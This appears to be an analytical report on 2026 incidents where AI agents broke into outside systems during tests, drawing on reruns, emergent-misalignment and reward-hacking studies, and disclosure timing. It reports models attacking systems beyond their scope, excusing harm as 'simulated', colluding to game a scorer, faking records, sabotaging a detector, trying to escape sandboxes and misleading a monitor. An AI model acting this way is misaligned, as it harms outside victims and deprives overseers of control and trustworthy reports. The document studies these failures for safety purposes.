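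Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions in words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. But the tool sometimes produces made-up details, and Anthropic considers this result only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state.

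### A model that assumed it had permission

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

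The edited reruns gave a clear result. "Reading" here means viewing public pages or user data, and "more serious acts" include changing data and trying to bypass access controls.

| What Anthropic added to the record | Reading only | More serious acts | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 67% |
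| A notice on the company's system denying permission | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected, because the model already treated the company as real. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version, in which case the true rate after the operator's note could still be as high as about 6%.

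Opus 4.7 has a tendency to go ahead when nobody has told it not to. It raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of unedited reruns, and none of the instructions in the four incidents listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. In the original incident, four separate runs attacked the same company. That also points to a tendency, though how often this happens depends on how many other runs of that test left the company alone.

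The July explanation was that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 had both attacked real systems that they believed were part of the exercise. The reruns imply different forecasts and precautions for the two models. Opus 4.7 should be much safer if it is given clear limits on what it may attack. Mythos 5 needs those limits repeated just before it acts, or proof that its target is real.

### A good act can be luck too

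The research model behaved better than the other two in one respect. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, though it wrongly decided this was a replica. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company off limits and stopped. Someone reading only this record might conclude that the model was careless but would back off once it knew the facts.

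The reruns give much less reason for confidence. Anthropic restarted the model from the point at which it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of these reruns, so with the same information it would usually have carried on for at least a while.

How much this matters depends on whether each decision is a new chance to stop. If the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it has a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90% chance within 400. If the decisions are closely linked, so that a model that carries on once will nearly always do so again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, a company that relied on the model to stop itself would have to accept a lot of damage before the model stopped, if it ever did.

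The earlier mistake, by contrast, reflected a tendency. When Anthropic replayed the period in which the model was deciding whether the internet was real, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Separate copies took 66% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, whereas the model had taken only 31% of it that way. Unlike Mythos 5, the model at least partly admitted its bias every time Anthropic asked about it afterwards.

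In another edit, Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without a penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then quit within four steps in every rerun from the point where its original target went offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit either. It tried to abandon its task, failed, and tried seven more times during the run. A model's tendency to break out of an exercise may therefore depend heavily on whether it has a legitimate way to give up.

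### Is a rare act a random one?

The distinction that Hägele and colleagues draw between systematic error (bias) and random error (variance) can also describe a single bad act. Suppose a model commits the act in a share p of reruns, and score each rerun 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The right score is always 0, so the average squared error is p. It splits into the two parts like this:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

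The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, so the variance makes up a share 1 − p of the error. For a yes-or-no act, the measure therefore depends only on how rare the act is. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 69% of unedited reruns, so its variance share is 31%. With the notice denying permission, the share rises to 77%, so the same model's error counts as more random because it acts against the company less often. A model that attacks in one rerun out of a hundred has a variance share of 99%, even if that rate never changes.

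Hägele and colleagues mostly measured errors on tasks with many possible answers, where the split is more informative. They found that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer, which is directly relevant to long incidents. Harder questions could have explained this result, so they also compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably less consistent, though about equally accurate. They expect capable AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and less often to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

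The Anthropic incidents fit this prediction only partly. The models did fail in long tasks, and the research model's decision to stop looks close to random. But Mythos 5 followed one plan for more than a thousand actions, despite repeated failures. It was pursuing the goal in its instructions, and the fault lay in the means it would use to reach that goal.

Hägele and colleagues also say they would expect systematic error to dominate if training rewarded something other than what the developer intended, because a more capable model may learn to pursue the wrong thing more reliably. They believe this hardly affected the tasks they tested.

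Anthropic looked for a cause of this kind in Mythos 5's training. It found milder biased reasoning in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late on, so training did not seem to be steadily rewarding it. But Anthropic had also trained a version of the model on tasks that it could not complete legitimately, rewarding it only if it accepted that it couldn't. Anthropic released a version trained without those tasks because its employees found that version more usable. It now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the problem, although it hasn't found a single root cause.

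If that is right, "isolated error" poorly describes what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic could correct the accidentally open internet connection in an afternoon, but every copy of the model carries the effects of its training.

### How far to trust the reruns

Most of the reruns began after the model had already taken many steps towards the harmful act. Given how quickly the effect of a reminder faded, the rates partly reflect the model's tendency to continue what it had started. They therefore don't estimate the chance that a fresh run of the same task would end in an attack. Estimating that would require running the task from the beginning many times.

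In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that inserting sentences they had written into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced on a rerun had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. A hand-written edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

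This concern applies less to the clues that Anthropic gave Mythos 5. They appeared in what the model read, not in its own reasoning, and the model clearly processed them, because they changed what it wrote. The concern applies more to another test of the research model, in which Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning. The model always stopped when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and never stopped when it stated that the internet was simulated. But a neutral sentence also raised the rate of stopping, from 5.5% to 14%, so merely inserting text may have had some effect.

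In the longer reruns, another Claude model also simulated the outside systems' responses, which may have differed from what the real systems would have sent.

The models' answers about themselves depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers told it that its operators would not read the reply. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is slightly uncomfortable, because the July reading came from taking the chain of thought at face value.

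Finally, Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results, and its staff could check only some of them. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions of a test than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict should be too strict in both versions. But the text being graded can also mislead a grader. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when the monitor could see it, because the claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

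### What drove the agents that attacked Hugging Face

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, could not run tests like these. About 95% of the agents ran on an OpenAI research model that the investigators could not query, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) instead relied on about 1,300 records and the messages the agents had left for each other.

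Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted method. These agents had soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

An agent's motive for a bad act affects how likely it is to act badly again. An agent trying to get answers has no reason to continue once it has them, but one trying to pass an inspection may interfere wherever it expects one, including in ordinary work that a program or a person reviews.

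More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. The same result from 533 independent reruns would be overwhelming evidence of a tendency, but these agents were reading each other's messages and often joined to help the others, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. They were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, and most had reached the board because they were looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. The figure is therefore strong evidence about agents in that situation but much weaker evidence about the model in general.

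Another reason for caution is that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the records, although the fakes that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded three questions that matter for a forecast: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover the last two.

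One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader's comment on the essay proposes the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. That explanation predicts similar behaviour whenever a capable agent has a task it can't complete honestly, even though it sounds more reassuring.

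### A gap in the tests or misalignment?

Some engineers see these incidents mainly as failures of testing. The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), whose author spent decades checking the designs of computer chips and self-driving cars, discusses another OpenAI incident from the same month. OpenAI had told a model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task materials included an instruction to post them publicly, and the model did so.

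OpenAI's Model Spec already covered this conflict. An explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks one found in task material, and a model should ask before doing something costly or irreversible. According to the blog, OpenAI's published tests for these rules include 47 prompts for the general rule about whose instructions come first, but none for the clause that applied here, on instructions that a user has implicitly delegated. OpenAI says it has separate internal tests for agents, so the real gap may be smaller.

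According to the blog, Zvi Mowshowitz sees the Hugging Face attack mainly as a case of misalignment. The blog also calls the behaviour misaligned, but gives equal weight to the failure to contain the agents.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because a missing test can explain why nobody knew that a model would do something, but not why the model did it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes. *System factors* include training, *contextual factors* include the task and the available tools, and *cognitive errors* are the agent's own failures of understanding or decision. In July, Anthropic mostly described a contextual factor, the open internet connection. In September, it added a cognitive error and possible system factors, without withdrawing the first explanation. It also admitted that its testing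 had never included an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution.

The choice of label still affects what a developer does next. A developer that sees only a missing test may add that test, train the model until it passes and consider the matter closed. The blog criticises OpenAI for something similar. OpenAI checked its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved, and those replays stay close to the known incidents even with some randomness.

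The blog instead proposes that testers vary the source of the conflicting instruction, the type of conflict, how late in the task it arises and whether the action can be undone. They would measure how often the model fails under each combination, and keep some cases out of training to check that a repair works beyond the examples used to make it. This would show whether a breach came from one unlucky combination or from a wider weakness in following instructions. The author acknowledges that it would not catch a model that had worked out how to defeat the tests.

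## Does one bad act predict others, in new situations and later models?

A hospital that hears that Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems during a hacking test might want to know whether it would do the same in another hacking test, whether it would cross similar lines while handling patient records, and whether the next Claude model will behave better. Reruns of the original incidents help answer only the first question, and they start when the model is already well into its task.

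To learn more, Anthropic recreated parts of the summer's incidents in simulation and ran eight of its released models from the beginning. An automated auditor, itself an AI system, set up each situation and played the people in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three scenarios:

- In a *hacking exercise*, the model had to find a hidden piece of information, but the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious software package or breaking into an outsider's system.
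- In *coding tasks* with no connection to security, the model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it worked.
- In a simplified version of the *Hugging Face attack*, the break-in was deliberately easy, so that the test measured willingness and not skill.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in coding tasks | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
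|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The first column, based on 150 runs, shows fairly clearly that Mythos 5 is much more likely than the other models to do serious harm in this kind of exercise, so its original breach was not a fluke.

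### The same model in a different situation

The other two columns give less support for generalising from the first. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, which did far less harm in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs but never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks.

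Suppose an observer is dealing with one of these eight models, chosen at random, and doesn't know which. At first, they should put the chance of severe harm in a hacking run at 33%, the average of the first column. If the model then does something severely harmful, it is more likely to be one of the worse models, and the forecast for its next hacking run rises to 45%. But the forecast that it will try to leave its sandbox in a coding task rises only from 39% to 42%, and the forecast for the Hugging Face scenario stays at zero. Among these models, one bad act is moderately good evidence about the same situation and almost no evidence about the other two.

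That calculation assumes the measured rates are accurate and covers only eight models from one developer. In a group where only some models had hostile aims, bad behavior in one situation might be a much stronger predictor of bad behavior in others.

Anthropic also gave the records of the original incidents to other models to continue, and the results varied just as much. Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time when it took over after Mythos 5 had committed itself to publishing its malicious package, but it almost always went ahead when it took over at the point where the unreleased research model began attacking its neighbours. Opus 5 would have looked like the safest model or one of the worst, depending on which incident an evaluator chose. These tests covered only the next step and put Opus 5 in the middle of another model's work, so neither result is an estimate of what it would do from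 a fresh start.

Mythos 5 acted recklessly in one simulated attack but left the simulated Hugging Face alone. One possible reason is that the instructions for the Hugging Face scenario ruled out exploiting an unrelated vulnerability, whereas in the hacking exercise a model could more easily treat anything within reach as allowed. If so, Mythos 5 should be more dangerous where the rules are vague, and a single overall rate for the model would hide this.

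### Why 82% is not a forecast for ordinary use

Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates of bad behaviour, because the auditor actively tries to draw it out. Nobody knows how often real users give Claude an impossible task with unclear permissions. If one task in 10,000 were like this, and Mythos 5 behaved as it did in the simulation, a company running a million tasks a month would still have about 82 seriously harmful incidents each month.

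The models' suspicions that their situations were fake make the numbers harder to interpret. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they believed they were in a simulation. All of these suspicions were correct, unlike Mythos 5's in the original incident.

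If a model does harm only when it thinks the situation is fake, its rate of harm has two parts:

rate of harm = share of runs in which it thinks the situation is fake × rate of harm in those runs

Two hypothetical models each think a simulation is fake 40% of the time and do harm in 75% of those runs, so both score 30% on a simulated test. On real systems, the first model wrongly suspects a simulation only 2% of the time, so it does harm in 1.5% of runs. The second can't tell real systems from simulated ones, so it does harm in 30% of runs, 20 times as often as the first. Mythos 5's behavior on the real internet looks much more like the second model's.

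Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. The second improvement is more reassuring because it should still help when a model mistakes a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic can't say how much of the remaining harm comes from biased reasoning and how much comes from a model correctly noticing that its supposed human colleagues write like an AI.

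### Misconduct that spreads through training

One model did attack the simulated Hugging Face. It was a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encouraged *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. The variant attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%) and the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, so training in one kind of misconduct had made a more serious kind much more likely.

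Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then began giving alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

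The rate depended heavily on the questions. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 2026 *Nature* version of their work reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on comparison datasets. Secure code did not produce broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause it. In the most informative comparison, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the misalignment largely disappeared. In another experiment, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was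 present, so an evaluator who tested it without the phrase could have found little wrong.

These models learned from examples that researchers had written. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used something closer to ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to cheating. When they asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

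MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. Good behavior in one setting was therefore a poor predictor of behavior in the other, much as in the simulations of the 2026 incidents.

### Does permission limit the spread?

In the computer security class comparison, the code was just as insecure, but the assistant had been asked to write insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect with reward hacking. When the training instructions told the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable, it still learned to do so nearly all the time, but misalignment in other areas fell by 75% to 90%.

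One explanation is that narrow training changes which kind of author the model imitates. Someone who hands over dangerous code without saying so is probably careless or malicious in other ways too, whereas someone who supplies it for a class is probably a teacher. A model that learns to write like the first person would also pick up that person's other habits. The rival explanation is that some of the adjustments that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

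Nadaf tested these accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Before any harmful training, he measured how the model's internal activity changed when its instructions described the same speaker as reckless rather than careful. The change was similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. Blocking this shared pattern throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results favour the idea that training draws on a general picture of a bad speaker already in the model. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tune was teaching.

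But his results fit poorly with the claim about permission. He trained some copies of the model on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and others on the version with an educational purpose, then collected 400 answers from each copy. The copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the others. Permission had not reduced the spread of misalignment, and the copies trained on the educational version looked slightly worse.

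The first training step did show a small difference in the expected direction. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers harder than educational code did. But the average difference was only about 7% of the push common to both, and it didn't show up in the model's answers by the end of training.

The study tested one small model, in which broad misalignment was rare under either kind of training. The 400 answers came from only eight questions, so a couple of unusual questions could account for the reversed order. The study doesn't overturn the much larger effects in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's model, but it suggests that permission may not help in every model, so a developer relying on it would need to check that it works in theirs.

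Behaviour that is permitted in training can also carry over to settings where it is harmful. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small open models on advice that was acceptable in its own setting. One set of examples encouraged researchers to keep and share their data. After this training, misaligned answers about the private data of mobile app users rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Another set dealt with choosing farm animals by sex, and afterwards misaligned answers about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

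Yet none of these models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. Training on acceptable conduct hardly affected the models' general behaviour, but the conduct spread to situations that resembled the training examples. Perhaps permission limits how widely misconduct spreads but doesn't stop it from spreading to similar cases. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same models permitted and forbidden versions of the same conduct and measuring both kinds of spread.

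### Training a model to misbehave and seeing it misbehave once

These experiments show what happens after researchers change a model by training it on thousands of examples of misconduct. They don't show that a model that writes one piece of insecure code, or cheats on one test, probably has wider faults. When a released model misbehaves once, the act doesn't change the model. To judge whether the model has wider faults, an observer needs to know how often models with and without them would act that way.

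Suppose 2% of models have picked up a broad tendency to misbehave from flawed training, and these models would do severe harm in 82% of runs of the hacking exercise, compared with 30% for other models. One harmful run would then raise the probability that a model has the tendency from 2% to only about 5%, because models without it also do severe harm often.

An attack on the simulated Hugging Face would be stronger evidence of a broad tendency, because only the variant trained in reward hacking carried one out. The best evidence is an act that ordinary models hardly ever commit. If models with the broad tendency attack in 38% of runs, as that variant did, and other models do so in at most 1%, a single attack raises the probability of the broad tendency from 2% to at least 44%.

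A breach during training can help cause later ones, an effect Heckman called state dependence. If a model cheats on a training task and the grader rewards it, the training makes similar acts more likely, so a developer that overlooks the breach may be teaching the model to repeat it.

### What a later model inherits

A developer usually trains its next model on much of the same data, with similar methods and in many of the same training environments, and the same people decide when it is ready. A flaw in any of these can therefore produce the same fault in several models, even if each one starts from new random weights.

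Mythos 5's habit of dismissing danger as simulated may have begun in training. Anthropic found training tasks with fake websites and applications in which the intended solution was unavailable. Models guessed passwords, made up data and reset other accounts, and sometimes justified this by saying that the site wasn't real. In one case, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Such behavior occurred in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Anthropic suspects that because so much training takes place in simulations, its models lean towards assuming that a situation is simulated whenever they are unsure. This resembles what Bakman and colleagues found, in that the model later applied a belief that was correct in training to situations where it was dangerous.

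Within the affected groups of tasks, the rate of such behaviour was 0.14% late in Mythos 5's training, 0.21% in Opus 5's and 0.022% in Mythos 5.1's. Opus 5 had a slightly worse rate than Mythos 5 but did much less harm in the hacking exercise, which suggests that a model's behaviour in training is an imperfect guide even to its own later behaviour.

Further training can substantially change a model's behavior. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of tasks that reward respecting limits. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway copy averaged about 5.2. The finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8, though both started from that copy and differed only in their later training.

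A harmful tendency may be harder to remove from a finished model than to prevent during training. In Nadaf's experiments, blocking the tendency during training worked, but three attempts to remove it afterwards by editing the model's numbers all failed. Bakman and colleagues found that mixing in examples about privacy reliably prevented the bad privacy advice, but mixing in general safety examples did not, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. A developer that responds to a breach by adding general safety training may therefore leave that fault in place.

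### How well one version predicts the next

The results of the hacking exercise allow a rough check of how well earlier models predict later ones. The four Claude 4 models averaged 27%, so a forecast for Mythos 5 based on that average would have been 55 percentage points too low. A forecast that Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would behave like Mythos 5 would then have been 49 to 70 points too high. The average of all five earlier models, 38%, would have been much closer for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but still far too high for Sonnet 5.

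The three newer models averaged 25%, about the same as the Claude 4 models, so in this exercise they did much better than Mythos 5 but not clearly better than the models before it. When one model is unusually bad, its successor will probably look better even if the developer fixes nothing, because unusual results seldom repeat. The coding tasks provide better evidence of progress, since attempts to leave the sandbox fell from an average of 52% in the Claude 4 models to 14% in the three newest.

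The improvement in biased reasoning is also fairly convincing. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 and the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had not been tracking this fault closely when it trained them, so they can't have improved merely because Anthropic trained them to pass that test. Future scores may be harder to interpret. Anthropic has added the new scenarios to its standard pre-release tests, and the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* lists a test of whether a model publishes harmful packages. If Anthropic adjusts its training until models pass, a pass will be weaker evidence about situations outside the test.

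The tests Anthropic had when it released Mythos 5 gave little warning. The model scored close to its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and the slight decline between two candidate versions was within the usual variation between training runs. Related models had shown milder signs. Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords, and Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. These acts look like warnings in hindsight, but system cards describe many odd incidents, and most are not followed by a real attack.

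### The argument from past models

Developers use assessments of past models to argue that new ones are safe. In 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of *sabotage*, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope.

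Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* claims that hidden misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, including Mythos 5. It bases this on experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with training deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the new models, and the results of its tests on them.

Experience with earlier models can't support such a strong claim by itself. Even if ten earlier models had all been free of severe, pervasive misalignment, the formula that BMW's engineers used for their sensors would give the next model a one-in-twelve chance of having it, if we began by treating every possible rate as equally likely. That estimate holds only if the new model resembles the old ones and Anthropic would have noticed the problem in them. Anthropic lists reasons to doubt both assumptions. Models' tendencies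 might change suddenly as they grow larger, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The other reasons add support, but they aren't fully independent. If models behave well because they recognise tests, the old models' clean record and the new model's good results may both be misleading for the same reason. An observer who treated the two as independent evidence would become too confident.

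The summer's break-ins don't refute Anthropic's claim about severe, pervasive misalignment, because Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task and its behaviour varied greatly between situations. The report separately discusses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and warns that it may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The incidents support that warning and are a reason to expect later models to fail in untested situations, which is different from expecting them to be hostile everywhere.

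In October, three METR researchers examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but they say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Those judgments are compatible, since a weak argument can have a correct conclusion. But reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, and cannot check whether the earlier models' records were as clean as it assumes.

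For METR's separate investigation of the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let METR read records from outside the period of the incidents and to let its own employees share confidential information. Those records could show how often Claude models had similar opportunities to misbehave and did nothing wrong. An observer needs to know that before using one breach to predict how the next model will behave.

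## How does the way a breach came to light change what it shows?

Customers and regulators usually learn of a breach only when someone notices it and makes it public. To update on it, they need the probability that they would hear about a breach by each kind of developer, which can be very different from the probability that such a developer commits one.

The earlier example compared an unreliable developer, which commits a breach in 30% of quarters, with a reliable one, which does so in 2%, and assumed that every breach became known. Suppose instead that the first developer is careless about monitoring too, so only 6% of its breaches become known. The second is careful, and 90% of its breaches become known. The chance of a known breach in any quarter is then:

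- for the careless developer, 30% × 6% = 1.8%
- for the careful developer, 2% × 90% = 1.8%

A known breach is equally likely from the careless developer and the careful one, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that a developer was careless should still think so after hearing of a breach. A quarter without a known breach is also uninformative, because its probability is 98.2% for both developers. Observers can't distinguish the two from the public record, however long it gets, even though the careless developer commits 15 times as many breaches.

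It helps to know who revealed the breach. Suppose there are two developers, one careful and one careless, and outsiders expose 5% of each one's breaches. The careful developer reports another 85% of its own, and the careless one reports only 1%.

| Who reveals the breach | Chance per quarter, careless developer | Chance per quarter, careful developer | Probability that the developer is careless, starting from 10% |
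|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 0.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Someone else | 1.5% | 0.1% | 62.5% |
| The observer doesn't know | 1.8% | 1.8% | 10% |

With these numbers, a voluntary report counts in the developer's favor, while exposure by someone else counts against it as much as the breach in the original example. But if a developer reports a breach because a newspaper is about to publish the story, that case belongs in the second row. A careless developer could also look careful by reporting its trivial breaches and hiding the serious ones.

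A clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful if few breaches come to light. If outsiders learn of only 6% of any developer's breaches, ten quarters without a known breach lower the probability that the developer is careless from 10% to 8.6%. If they learn of every breach, the same record lowers it to 0.4%.

Better monitoring can also make a developer look worse. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that it had generally reviewed evaluation records after the fact, and only a sample of them. It has since built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. If such a system raised the share of breaches that became known from 6% to 60%, the developer would have ten times as many known breaches without behaving any worse.

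*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed their restrictions or tried to. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. The total partly reflects how hard people had started looking for such incidents.

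### The order of discovery in 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching about 141,000 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic's search was fast but incomplete. In August, while collecting records for METR, the company found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

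Other developers' cases emerged over the same two months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | July | July | 21 July | The victim noticed |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| A Meta model breaks into an outside organisation | Months before disclosure | By early August | By 7 August | Reviews of tests run by the same contractor |
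| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | September | Anthropic's preparation for METR's investigation |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | The contractor told Google, and the Wall Street Journal told the public |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in California) | By 12 August | Late September | OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack |

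The break-ins were spread over at least the first seven months of the year, but they became public between July and September, many of them because developers checked old records. The most recent incident became public first, and the oldest took about eight months to emerge. Someone who dated the incidents by their headlines would therefore mistake them for a sudden wave.

Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after learning of them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

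OpenAI was also slow to report the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the Australian government released in November. OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, but used an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

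OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking a report before sending it is reasonable, but the portal stayed online with the flaw for those four weeks. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the breach and how the company had handled it.

The email also understated what had happened. In it, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI was saying the model had retrieved some. Anthropic's first account had also been too mild about both the number of incidents and their cause. An observer should therefore treat a developer's first report as provisional,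 especially if it comes out within days.

### Which discoveries count as separate evidence?

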